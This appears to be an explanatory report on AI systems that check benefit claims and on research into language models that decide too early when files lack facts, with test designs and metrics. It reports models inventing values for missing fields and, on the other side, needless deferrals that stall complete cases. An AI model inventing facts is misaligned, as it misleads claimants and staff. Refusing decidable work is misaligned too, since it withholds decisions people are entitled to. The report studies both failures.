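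### Michigan's check of food assistance payments

Michigan now uses AI to check payments under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people on low incomes buy food. David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool reads a case before the department approves the payment and flags possible errors for staff. Erin Stover, a department spokesperson, said that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision.

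Public descriptions do not make clear whether the tool is a language model. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* identifies it as the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) and reports that it uses AI alongside rule-based indicators. Stover told Michigan Advance that it runs on Google's Vertex AI, but that platform supports both generative AI and other kinds of machine learning. She also said that the department does not process cases with "public-facing" generative AI, which rules out a public chatbot but not a language model inside the state's own system. The department has used a separate tool for several years to convert payslips and other scanned documents into text.

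Knezek told the senators that the tool had done 17,500 case reads in three months. Michigan Public reports that the tool found more than $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 of these reads, or roughly $100 per read. Blake attributes the $150,000 to all 17,500, which would be less than $9 per read. Both accounts call the errors "potential", and state officials have not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly, so the total could include correct payments that the tool mistook for errors.

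Incomplete files are part of the problem the tool is meant to solve. Michigan Department of Health and Human Services' *SNAP Payment Error Rate* lists wrong income figures, gaps in verification and incomplete case documentation among the main sources of payment errors. A tool would help if it alerted a caseworker that the March payslip was missing. If it instead filled in March from older payslips and reported the difference as an error, it would repeat the mistake of Robodebt on a smaller scale. Stover described the tools as flagging discrepancies, but that description does not specify how they treat missing figures.

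Knezek also said the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud". Most payment errors are unintentional, and the most damaging mistake in MiDAS was to treat payment errors as proof of fraud. In MiCARA, unlike MiDAS, staff make the decision, but a flag that suggests fraud could still influence how a caseworker interprets a gap in the file.

Michigan has a strong financial reason to reduce errors in SNAP payments. Under a 2025 federal law, most states with a payment error rate of at least 6% will have to pay 5% to 15% of the cost of SNAP benefits, which the federal government used to cover in full. Michigan's rate rose from 9.53% in fiscal 2024 to 9.89% in fiscal 2025, and the state could have to pay $300 million, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*.

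The state's error rate counts overpayments and underpayments, but not wrongful denials. If a caseworker enters too high an income for a family, the mistake can raise the rate if it leads to an underpayment, but not if it leads to a denial. A falling error rate therefore could not rule out that Michigan denies more claims because of the tool, though the rule is not evidence that it does.

The ACLU of Michigan asked for the error rates of the state's AI tool in a letter sent on 30 July, *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026). It wanted the rates for applicants with incomplete or unusual documents and for those with limited English. It also asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output, and how many of the applications the tool checked ended in a grant, a denial or a recalculated payment. Federal guidance requires states to get approval before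 using machine learning to assess SNAP claims, and the group asked for any documents Michigan submitted.

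## Designs that make a system ask instead of guess

The simplest way for an agency to discourage guessing is to tell the model to defer. Another design makes the model check the file against a list of requirements before it answers. A third has the model extract the facts and leaves the decision to ordinary code. Researchers have tried all of these, though mostly on cases they wrote themselves.

### Telling the model to defer

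The four systems in the Colorado unemployment test rarely deferred when prompted for a clear determination. Afane and colleagues then gave three of them a longer prompt, with instructions to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing, to name the missing facts and not to assume unstated ones. The longer prompt also included instructions to identify each legal requirement, check deadlines and thresholds, and apply the relevant case law.

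| System | Correct on complete questions | Deferred on incomplete questions | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% → 68% | 30% → 90% | 54% → 80% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% → 88% | 15% → 65% | 48% → 75% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84% → 90% | 8% → 44% | 42% → 64% |

With the instruction, GPT 5.2 deferred three times as often on incomplete questions, but it got about a third of the complete ones wrong. The instruction helped it tell the two kinds apart, since its deferrals rose far more when facts were missing, but also made it more cautious on complete questions. Sonnet 4.5 avoided this problem but still ruled on more than half of the incomplete questions.

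Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the caseload. Let s be the share of files that are incomplete. The longer prompt gains GPT 5.2 60 points on those files and loses it 17 points on the rest, so the two effects cancel out when

0.60 × s = 0.17 × (1 − s), which gives s ≈ 0.22

The instruction reduces the total number of errors when more than 22% of claims need more information. Colorado's adjudicators asked for more information in 87% of the claims in their trial, all from workers who had quit, so the instruction would help there. An office that mostly handles undisputed layoffs could fall below 22%. The calculation gives needless deferrals and premature decisions equal weight, which an agency may not accept.

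The medical test *ClinDet-Bench* found a similar trade-off across eight models and three prompts. Models that did better on undecidable cases tended to do worse on cases that were incomplete but decidable. The most cautious prompt encouraged models to choose "unable to determine" when uncertain. With that prompt, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 64% to 86% on undecidable cases but fell from 81% to 62% on decidable ones. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception to this trade-off, which the paper calls inevitable. It improved from 43% to 67% on undecidable cases and still got every decidable one right.

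When the models reasoned step by step, they made 125 errors, 102 of them by assuming a plausible value for a missing item. Asking a model to check its own answer did not help it recognise which cases were undecidable.

Afane and colleagues also tried five established prompting methods on GPT 5.2, all with the longer prompt:

- In chain-of-thought, the model writes out its reasoning step by step.
- In tree-of-thoughts, it explores several lines of reasoning.
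- In self-consistency, it works through the problem several times and looks for agreement.
- In Reflexion, it criticises and revises its own answer.
- In multi-agent debate, several copies of the model argue with each other.

The researchers then added an explicit instruction to look for gaps to each method.

| Method | Complete | Incomplete | Complete, looking for gaps | Incomplete, looking for gaps |
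|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 87% | 57% | 74% | 87% |
| Tree-of-thoughts | 81% | 64% | 53% | 96% |
| Self-consistency | 85% | 58% | 72% | 84% |
| Reflexion | 84% | 56% | 50% | 91% |
| Multi-agent debate | 76% | 49% | 50% | 87% |

Without the extra instruction, the methods scored 61–71% overall, below the 80% GPT 5.2 reached with the longer prompt alone. The methods are designed to find the best answer, and the added reasoning apparently made the model more likely to give one. Agreement between several attempts is also weak evidence if they all tend to guess. With the extra instruction, the methods caught most of the gaps but failed on up to half of the complete questions. Only chain-of-thought scored slightly higher overall than the longer prompt, at 81%.

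### A checklist before the decision

Afane and colleagues designed their own method, Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists (SPEC), to force a check for missing facts before any ruling. It works in five steps:

1. A planning model reads the question and writes instructions for the later steps. The system then copies the relevant passages from the law and the adjudicators' guide word for word, without drawing any conclusion.
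2. The model turns these passages into a checklist of what the statute requires, what the guide says to consider and what past court decisions demand.
3. It compares each item with the case. It marks the item "satisfied" and quotes the passage that shows this, or marks it "unaddressed" and judges whether the gap is critical.
4. In a separate review, the model checks both earlier results and can overturn them.
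5. If no critical gap remains, the system decides. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and names what is missing.

Step 2 produces the requirements R, step 3 compares them with the facts F to find the information gap G, and step 4 corrects G. A gap counts as critical only if the law requires the missing fact or the fact could determine the outcome.

Under SPEC's prompts, the model also may not conclude that something did not happen just because nobody mentioned it, or resolve a gap in either side's favour. If the worker and the employer contradict each other on a decisive point, the model must treat the conflict as a gap. But SPEC accepts any stated fact that nothing else in the case contradicts. If Ms Ortiz wrote that she paid for her own heating, SPEC would treat this as established, although the city might want to see a bill.

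With Sonnet 4.5, SPEC was correct on 89% of both complete and incomplete questions. With only the longer prompt, the same model scored 90% on complete questions and 44% on incomplete ones. SPEC's score on incomplete questions ranged from 83% to 100%, depending on how many facts were missing. It still ruled prematurely on about 15 of the 139 incomplete questions and failed on about 12 complete ones.

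The researchers tested simpler versions to see which parts mattered.

| Version | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPEC | 89% | 89% |
| Fixed prompts in place of tailored ones | 86% | 83% |
| Checklist and comparison merged | 85% | 73% |
| Comparison and review merged | 85% | 70% |
| All three merged into one step | 83% | 75% |

Even the version with a single merged step deferred on 75% of the incomplete questions, compared with 44% for the longer prompt, so much of the gain seems to come from making the model list the requirements at all. Keeping the three steps separate raised the rate by another 14 percentage points. Afane and colleagues consider the independent review the most important part because merging it caused the largest drop, but the evidence for that ranking is weak, since the difference between 70% and 75% is about seven questions.

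SPEC costs more to run than a single prompt because it calls the model several times per case, and each step receives the output of all earlier steps. The version with fixed prompts scored 84% overall, five points below the full version, but an agency might still prefer it because staff could review the prompts once and know that every later case would use the same ones.

The choice of model also affected SPEC's results, with SPEC more likely to decide when using Gemini 3 and more likely to defer when using GPT 5.2. The same team wrote SPEC's rules and the test questions, and the team has not yet tested SPEC on real adjudication records or with adjudicators asking it follow-up questions.

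### Separate models for checking and deciding

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, also found that one model does worse when it has to check for gaps and decide at the same time. They trained six small models of the kind an agency could run on its own hardware. Each case gave evidence about an uncertain event and the cost of two possible mistakes. For example, a college must decide whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the college should offer support when the chance of dropping out is at least

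100 ÷ (100 + 1,000) ≈ 9.1%

In half of the cases, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about how long the support takes. Before training, and with a plain prompt, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11–43% of cases. After training, they did so in 85–99.7% of cases. But on complete cases, the trained models still chose an action that contradicted their own estimate 12–27% of the time.

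The researchers then used one trained model only to look for missing costs. It passed complete cases to a second model trained only to decide, whose error rate was 2–18%. For five of the six models, this pairing gave the best results, with 88–99% of cases handled correctly from start to finish. However, the task was easier than reading a claim because the missing item was always one of two known costs. In a claim file, the model must first work out which facts the law makes relevant.

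### Letting code work out what is still possible

When a rule consists of numbers and yes-or-no conditions, ordinary code can test whether the file settles the case. *ClinDet-Bench* gives the test for medical scores. Let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow, and T the threshold for treatment. The case is decidable if

S_min ≥ T or S_max < T

Otherwise the missing items could put the patient on either side of the threshold, and someone has to ask.

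Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, built a system in which a language model reads a medical note and marks each input to a risk score as present, absent or unknown. The model must give an exact quote for everything it reports as found. If the quote does not appear word for word in the note, the code changes the input to unknown. The code then computes every score still possible and asks only about inputs that could change the patient's risk category.

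In the HEART score for chest pain, for instance, 0–3 points means low risk and 4–6 means moderate risk. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, adds 0–2 points. If a patient has 2 points and the troponin result is missing, the total could be from 2 to 4, which could mean low or moderate risk, so the system asks for the result. If the patient has 0 points, the total cannot exceed 2, so the risk is low whatever the result and the system does not ask.

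The study compared this design with three others on 1,200 invented emergency cases covering six risk scores. One design asked about every missing input. Another treated missing inputs as normal, following a standard benchmark for medical calculations. The third was an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5, which read the note, asked its own questions and decided when to answer. A program simulated the clinician who answered the questions. In the "unreliable" condition, it could not answer 10% of questions and answered another 5% wrongly.

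| | Code with ranges | Ask about every gap | Opus 5.5 agent | Missing equals normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Questions per case | 0.92 | 1.78 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Questions that could not change the outcome | 0% | 48.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Answered too early | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 40.0% |
| Correct, unreliable clinician | 87.0% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 88.0% |
| Answered too early, unreliable clinician | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 38.7% |

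When the clinician was unreliable, treating missing inputs as normal gave the highest accuracy, but only because the study counted a deferral as an error. This design rarely asks the clinician questions, so it rarely gets the answer "I don't know" and rarely has to defer. However, it placed 8.4% of patients in a risk category that was too low, compared with 0.3% for the code with ranges. An agency choosing by accuracy alone could therefore pick the most dangerous of these designs.

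On notes full of abbreviations and typing errors, the agent was slightly more accurate than the code with ranges (99.8% against 98.6%), and Vera Zúñiga does not claim that his design is more accurate than a capable agent. The code's advantage is that it cannot answer while two categories remain possible, whereas an agent usually waits but sometimes answers anyway.

The main results used Claude Haiku 4.5 to read the notes, but the design also works with a much smaller model. A model with 9 billion parameters running on a laptop reached 99.8% on clean notes, although it missed 17% of the findings that the notes recorded as absent. It marked these as unknown, so the system asked about them, using 1.23 questions per case. In a benefits office, the same mistake would mean asking applicants for something they had already sent, which is annoying but less harmful than a wrong denial.

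The range is reliable only if the extracted facts are. Haiku marked an unmentioned finding as absent about 26 times in the 1,200 cases, and each error can make a case look settled when it is not. A clinician could catch some errors by confirming the values with the lowest model confidence. Confirming about 18 values caught 9 errors, but catching 19 errors required confirming nearly 1,000 values.

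The three labels also do not cover conflicting evidence. If the model must mark Ms Ortiz's heating costs as present, absent or unknown, it may rely on the gas bill and ignore the landlord's letter. An agency would need a fourth label for conflicts.

*Unknown is not normal* is a preprint by a single author, the emergency physician Vera Zúñiga. A model in the same family as Haiku wrote its notes, which probably made them easier for Haiku to read, so the accuracy figures are likely too high. Vera Zúñiga also examined 584 real case reports. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the risk category, and for the HEART score only 13% did. Treating missing findings as normal gave the correct category for 69% of the reports.

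### A benefit with two missing amounts

The same method can work for a means-tested benefit. Suppose a household qualifies for a rent supplement if its monthly wages plus other income, minus a deduction, come to at most $1,500. Mr Adeyemi's payslip shows wages of $1,100. His file contains nothing about other income, which can be anything from $0 to $600, or about the deduction, which can be anything from $0 to $300. The code computes

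lowest total = $1,100 + $0 − $300 = $800

highest total = $1,100 + $600 − $0 = $1,700

The $1,500 limit lies between the two, so the system has to ask. The next table adds two applicants with the same gaps.

| Wages | Lowest total | Highest total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | $800 | $1,700 | Ask |
| $1,900 | $1,600 | $2,500 | Deny, because even the lowest total is over the limit |
| $800 | $500 | $1,400 | Grant, because even the highest total is under the limit |

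A system that treated blanks as zero would put Mr Adeyemi's total at $1,100 and grant the claim. If he had $600 of other income and no deduction, his true total would be $1,700, and the agency might later reclaim the money.

The code can also choose which question to ask first. Mr Adeyemi qualifies if his other income is $400 or less, whatever the deduction is, or if the deduction is $200 or more, whatever his other income is. If every amount in each range is equally likely, asking about other income settles the case two times in three, and asking about the deduction settles it one time in three. The system should therefore start with other income and ask about the deduction only if the answer is above $400.

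The limits of each range need a source too. A rule may cap a deduction at $300, but other income usually has no legal maximum. Without one, the highest possible total is unlimited, so the code can never grant a claim before asking, though it can still deny the applicant who earns $1,900. If developers set the maximum at $600 because few applicants have more, the system would ask fewer questions, but it would be guessing about the applicants who do.

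The denial at $1,900 depends entirely on the wage figure. If the model had misread a year-to-date total as one month's pay, the range would be wrong and the system would not ask a question. An agency could require a person to check the payslip before any denial that the system reached without asking a question.

### Turning written rules into code

Someone has to write the rule as code before a computer can test it, and the early legal expert systems stalled at this step. Language models can now write a first version of the code.

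*NeSy-RAG* (Gann and Gertz, 2026) uses a model to translate passages from the UK government's website into small programs made of yes-or-no conditions. For example, one passage says that a person who does not claim marriage allowance may be able to claim married couple's allowance if either partner was born before 6 April 1935. The program asks about both facts. If the user cannot answer a question, the software runs the program once with "yes" and once with "no". If the two results differ, it reports that it needs more information.

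When several questions are unanswered, code has to test combinations of answers. Suppose a rule requires two facts and both are unknown. If the code varies each fact while assuming the other is false, the result is always "no", so both facts look irrelevant even though both matter.

On 8,276 test questions, NeSy-RAG was correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the same model using ordinary retrieval and follow-up questions. It was still wrong nearly four times in ten, which is far too often for an agency to rely on it. The test always supplied the intended passage, mixed with unrelated ones, so search errors in real use could lower the score further.

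*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes the Aethis Eligibility Module, which also has a model write rules from legislation and then runs them as fixed code. The model must cite the provision behind each rule. If the citation is missing or invalid, the software links the rule to the provision with the most similar meaning. Similarity does not prove that the rule came from that provision, so a lawyer should check those links first. An error in a rule affects every case it applies to, as it did in the veterans' department's system for survivor payments. But a lawyer can read the rule before anyone uses it.

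### Forms that accept a blank

Agencies often ask a model to fill in a form with named fields so that other software can read the output. The design of the form can itself cause the model to guess. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave 13 models information that could not support an answer, such as a social media post with 12,400 likes but no visible replies, and asked how people had reacted. The models answered in ordinary prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required a value in every field. The table shows how often five of them invented a reaction.

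| Model | Prose | Form allowing "insufficient evidence" | Form requiring values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction when the form let it decline, but always invented one when the form required values. Haiku refused to complete the form that required values, and so did Opus in most trials. Nine smaller, openly available models invented a reaction in 60–100% of trials even when the form let them decline. In a separate check with only ten trials per model, an instruction not to infer people's feelings made no difference to four of six models when the fields required values.

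Fields with a fixed list of options were the most harmful in *PhantomFill*, another single-author preprint with invented inputs. When Usman gave GPT-5.5 a support ticket for a call that nobody had transcribed, the model chose a mood for the customer in all 20 trials. It never invented a quotation from the customer, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. *PhantomFill* did not test benefit claims, but a case form with a drop-down list for "reason for leaving" has the same weakness.

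Developers sometimes tell a model to guess. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting information from images, instructs models to fill a missing required field with a preset default, or with the first listed option if there is no default. This keeps the output in the right format for a test. Under the same rule, if a claim form listed "misconduct, resignation, layoff" and had no default, the model would record misconduct whenever the file did not give a reason for the job loss.

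*ExtractBench* (2026) scores a model's output by distinguishing fields that have a value, fields that are explicitly empty, and fields the model left out, so it can count invented values separately from omitted ones. An agency would also have to distinguish a value that is unknown from one that does not exist, because an empty field could mean either.

These results support a few rules that code can enforce on every case:

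- Each field accepts "unknown" as an answer distinct from "no" and from zero, and has no default value.
- A value counts only if the model supplies a quote that the code can find in the source document.
- The code blocks a decision while any unknown field could change the outcome.
- If the model refuses or breaks the format, the case goes to a member of staff. The software does not repeat the request until the form is full.

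The third rule would have stopped the recommendation on the veterans' department's ceiling-lift contract, without delaying cases in which the missing information wouldn't change the decision.

Offering "unknown" as an answer does not stop every model from guessing, as the smaller models in *PhantomFill* show. Vera Zúñiga's small model did much better, perhaps because it had to support each claim with a quote. The task may also explain the difference, since reading a finding from a note is different from describing a crowd's mood.

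### Sending the question

After a system identifies missing information, someone still has to ask the applicant for it. In the Colorado trial, Magesh and colleagues found that questionnaires averaged 4.3 questions, up from 3.8, when a model drafted them for adjudicators to edit. Adjudicators saved only four seconds on average, which could easily be due to chance, and the state's quality reviewers did not rate the questionnaires as better overall.

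Longer questionnaires burden claimants, who have to understand and answer every question while they wait for a decision. In Vera Zúñiga's experiment, nearly half of the questions from the design that asked about every gap could not have changed the outcome. Checking what each answer could change before a model drafts anything would remove such questions. The Colorado trial did not include this check, which would be hard to build for workers who quit because their claims often depend on whether they had good cause.

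In 90 comparisons, the reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts 54% of the time and Colorado's original questionnaires 31% of the time, with the rest tied. The sample is small, but the result suggests that such a tool could help an office under more pressure than the one in the trial.

### Standards that code cannot settle

Code can compute the range of a household's income because the rule fixes how each amount counts. It can't do the same for "good cause", which has no minimum or maximum and no complete list of facts that establish it. The law leaves the adjudicator to decide, for example, how much weight to give a long commute relative to a sick parent.

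A system can hide this problem by turning the standard into a yes-or-no condition. If the code needs a value for "had good cause", it might ask the worker, "Did you have good cause to quit?" Most people would answer "yes", and the system would record a legal conclusion as though it were a fact. The code would then run with no sign that anything was missing.

Colorado's rule on unreasonable pay cuts, which also requires that the worker objected and did not accept the new terms, shows the limits of a checklist. SPEC can find that the file omits the circumstances listed in the state's guide, but a model then has to judge which of them matter enough to delay the decision. The model can become presumptuous again at this step, because it is no longer just matching facts to requirements.

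Code can still apply the parts of the rule that don't require judgement. If the record shows that the worker accepted the lower pay, a claim based on the pay cut fails however unreasonable the cut was, and nobody needs to ask about the employer's finances. If the worker objected, the system can collect the listed circumstances and ask for any that are missing. Two adjudicators with the same complete file could still disagree about whether a cut from $35 to $25 an hour was unreasonable, so the system should mark that point as undecided and leave it to a person.

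## How to test for premature decisions and find them in use

Even a system built to defer can decide too early, as SPEC did on about 15 of the 139 incomplete Colorado questions. Before deployment, an agency can measure how often this happens by running the system on files with known correct answers. Once the system is in use, nobody knows the answers in advance, so staff have to rely on warning signs and on re-deciding a sample of cases.

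### Removing one fact at a time

The basic test starts from cases that adjudicators have already decided on a complete file.

1. Testers run the system on the complete file and check that it reaches the right outcome.
2. They remove one fact that the rule requires and leave everything else unchanged.
3. They run the system again and check that it now defers and names the missing fact.
4. They put the fact back and repeat the test with the next one.

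Each incomplete file is paired with a complete version of the same file. A system that denies both versions has not responded to the missing records, and neither has one that defers on both, since it is cautious even when the file is complete.

Taking out a document does not always take out the fact. If Ms Ortiz's lease also stated that tenants pay for their own heating, her file would settle the point without the gas bill. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, checked for this in 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, which ask the solver to work out an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. For each example j they calculated

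D(j) = number of questions that need a word found only in example j

An example with a score above zero is "load-bearing", and 46 of the puzzles had at least one. In a puzzle about the Pali language, only one example contained the word for "is", which two questions needed. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring example from each puzzle and told three leading models to abstain if the information was insufficient. The models rarely abstained and often still answered correctly. They may have seen the published puzzles in training or worked out the missing word from related forms, which the score does not account for. An agency can similarly look for load-bearing documents by listing, for each required fact, every document in the file that establishes it.

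Removing information from a file sometimes leaves the outcome unchanged, as when Ms Ortiz's income is already over the limit. Such files belong in the test too, with "deny" as the correct answer, because they show whether the model defers decisions needlessly.

Testers also have to avoid signalling which files are incomplete. If every incomplete file is shorter or has a blank space where the payslip was, a system can pass by noticing that difference, without comparing the file with the rule. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of AI assistants, pairs 100 answerable questions about charts and screens with 100 unanswerable ones that keep the same topic, cues and answer format. It also records whether a file name, a template or general knowledge could reveal the answer to each question.

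A tester can also hide the gap by replacing the evidence with something similar. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) uses excerpts from US court opinions that cite an earlier case. The model has to choose which of five statements describes the earlier case's holding, meaning what the court decided. Demir added the option "none of these" and, in 1,670 of 5,314 questions, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from an unrelated case. In Ms Ortiz's file, a tester could replace the gas bill with a water bill, which is also a household bill in her name but proves nothing about heating.

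A deferral is more useful if it asks for the right fact. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of large models, includes a test of this with legal questions that lack one to six facts. In one question, a goat has injured two farmhands, but the text omits who owns it and which state's law applies. Let R be the share of missing facts that the model names and P the share of the facts it names that are really missing. The score is

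F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

If a model's only question is who owns the goat, P = 1 and R = 0.5, so the score is 0.56. If its questions cover both missing facts and two irrelevant ones, P = 0.5 and R = 1, so the score is 0.83. The formula penalises an overlooked fact more than an unnecessary question. An agency that worries about long questionnaires could weight P and R more equally.

### Adding real gaps and conflicts

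Gaps in real records are messier than deleted facts and probably harder to spot, although Afane and colleagues did not measure the difference. A system that passes the deletion test could therefore still fail on ordinary claims.

Tests should include files that were incomplete when they arrived. An agency has plenty of these in its archive, along with later correspondence that shows what was missing and whether it changed the outcome. Testers should give the system only the papers the agency held when it first read the file. Two adjudicators can independently mark each file as ready to decide or not. If they disagree, the file has no single correct answer and should go into a separate group.

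The set also needs files in which the worker and the employer contradict each other, and files with evidence that looks relevant but is not, such as an expired lease. Demir makes a similar point about legal research, where a cited case may exist but come from the wrong jurisdiction or have since been overruled.

Developers should not see the files used to calculate the final score. Demir used a random 30% of the questions to choose how cautious certain systems should be, then reported those systems' results on the other 70%.

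### When the answer is right without the evidence

A harsher test removes all the relevant evidence, as Pavlíček and colleagues did for 300 claims in their November 2026 fact-checking study. They replaced it with the same number of passages on related topics, usually eight, so neither the length nor the format showed the change.

It is hard to say how many of the verdicts the models still gave were errors. The smaller Qwen model matched the professional fact-checkers on 27 of its 43 verdicts and the larger one on 17 of its 21, whether through memory, a real clue or luck. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore treat the number of verdicts as a measure of how often a model decides without the intended evidence, not as a clean error rate.

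A benefit claim is easier to score, because the missing fact concerns a private person and the model cannot have learned it. Suppose two tenants submit identical files with no information about heating, and only one of them pays for it. A system that grants both claims is right about one tenant and wrong about the other, but it had no better reason for the correct decision. Testers should count both decisions as premature. They can also record how often such decisions are right, since an unexpectedly high share suggests that the files contain a clue the testers overlooked.

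### The measures

Five measures describe how a system handles a mix of complete and incomplete files. A file is incomplete here if a missing fact could change the outcome, and every decision on such a file counts as wrong.

- Coverage = files decided / all files
- Error among decided cases = wrong decisions / files decided
- Premature-decision rate = incomplete files decided / incomplete files
- Needless-deferral rate = complete files deferred / complete files
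- Denial share of errors = wrongful denials / (wrongful denials + wrongful grants)

In an invented test, a system receives 100 incomplete and 100 complete files. It decides 20 of the incomplete files, denying 15 and granting 5, so its premature-decision rate is 20%. It defers on 10 of the complete files, a needless-deferral rate of 10%, and decides the other 90, with 4 wrongful denials and 2 wrongful grants. Its coverage is 110/200, or 55%. Counting every decision on an incomplete file as an error, 26 of the 110 decisions (24%) are errors, and 19 of those 26 (73%) are denials.

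A model that decides a smaller share of cases (lower coverage) can still be wrong more often on the cases it decides. With the evidence present, the smaller Qwen model in the fact-checking study decided 68% of claims and was wrong on 25% of those. The larger Qwen model decided 49% and was wrong on 19% of those. A third model, Nemotron, decided 26% but was wrong on 28% of those.

Demir's results show how a single accuracy score can hide the difference between models. Three of the five models in the table are "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The other two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, are ordinary language models.

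| Model | Correct on the original test | Chose a holding when none was right | Answered "none" needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 38% | 4% |
| pplx-decider | 88% | 57% | 2% |
| d1-ultra | 85% | 41% | 10% |
| Jev | 78% | 30% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 86% | 2% |

The first two models tied on the original test, where the right holding is always among the options. When the right holding was removed, pplx-decider chose a wrong one far more often than the other model did. Jev made this mistake least often, but it abstained needlessly many times and was ten points less accurate than either of the first two on the original test. Demir used a single prompt for each kind of model and the lowest available reasoning setting for the ordinary models, so other prompts or reasoning settings could change the ranking.

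### Why overall accuracy misleads

Overall accuracy depends on how many of the test files are incomplete. If s is that share, a the accuracy on incomplete files and b the accuracy on complete ones, then

overall accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b

In the Colorado test, s was 56%. The next table applies the systems' baseline scores to two other caseloads.

| System | 10% incomplete | 56% incomplete (the test) | 87% incomplete |
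|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 80% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 | 83% | 48% | 25% |
| NotebookLM | 82% | 44% | 19% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 42% | 18% |
| A program that always defers | 10% | 56% | 87% |

For GPT 5.2, the last column is 0.87 × 0.30 + 0.13 × 0.85 ≈ 0.37. In an office where few files have gaps, GPT 5.2 would rank third of the four systems, and all four would appear reasonably accurate. In an office where most files have gaps, it would rank first but still be wrong more often than right.

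The 87% is only an illustration. It comes from Colorado's trial with workers who had quit, but the test questions also cover other kinds of claim. The adjudicators may also have asked for facts that would not have changed the outcome. An agency should estimate s from its own files and publish the two accuracy figures separately so that others can apply them to a different caseload.

The two kinds of error also differ in cost. Demir scores a system by

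cost = k × wrong citations + needless reviews

where k is how many needless reviews are as bad as one wrong citation. With k = 1, a cheap decision model alone did about as well as anything else. With k = 10, the best arrangement usually sent more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less.

The same weight can change which prompt an agency should choose. The longer prompt in the Colorado test gained GPT 5.2 60 points on incomplete questions and cost it 17 on complete ones, so with equal weights it pays off once more than 22% of files are incomplete. If one premature decision is as bad as five needless deferrals, and all the lost points are needless deferrals, the threshold becomes

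5 × 0.60 × s = 0.17 × (1 − s), which gives s ≈ 0.05

Demir knows of no empirical estimate of k for legal research. For a benefit programme, the agency would have to choose a value and defend it.

### How many files a test needs

A small test can easily miss a rare failure. If a system decides prematurely on a share p of incomplete files, the chance that it makes no such error in n independent files is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

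p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Incomplete files tested with no failure | Rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had no serious failures in the 50 questions of the medical test, which is consistent with a serious failure rate of up to about 6%. Even a rate of 1% would mean 500 premature decisions a year in an office that receives 50,000 incomplete claims. A single failure in 300 files would be consistent with a rate of up to about 1.6%.

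The calculation is valid only if the files are independent and resemble the real caseload. Thirty versions of each of ten claims are not 300 independent files. Each type of claim also needs its own sample, because finding no premature decisions in claims from workers who quit is little evidence about claims from workers who were dismissed.

Comparing two systems also takes a large sample. With 300 claims, Pavlíček and colleagues could reliably detect a difference between most pairs of procedures only if it was at least roughly four to eight percentage points. An agency that tests two products on 300 files should not choose one just because it scored three points higher.

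### Public Benefits Bench

The largest public test in this area is Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which covers SNAP, the US food assistance programme. It contains 459 questions like those applicants and recipients ask, covering all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. The published scores use a random 230 of them. For each question, SNAP experts validated a list of about seven things that a reliable response should include, and a model's score is the share of these it includes.

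In a study first published in June 2026, Vals AI tested models with and without a simulated client conversation, and with and without web search. In the conversation, GPT-5.5 played a client who opened with a short question, such as whether a one-time bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and revealed details like the amount later. The model being tested answered the question, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the response.

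| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Conversation raised the average score by about 25 points and web search by about 5. On 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 76.9%, using both. Vals AI concludes that even this score is well below what people would need to rely on the answers without supervision.

Small gaps in the ranking may mean little. Opus 4.7 agreed with experts on 80.6% of the 124 criteria they graded themselves, and when it disagreed, it was more often too strict than too lenient. Results for single topics are even less reliable. For example, only six questions concern overpayments or fraud.

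The benchmark tests missing facts only indirectly. The gain from conversation suggests that asking the client for details matters a great deal, but the benchmark does not score deferral. A model can lose marks for answering too early if the criteria depend on a detail it never requested, but the published score does not separate this from ignorance of the rules. The models also advise clients rather than decide claims.

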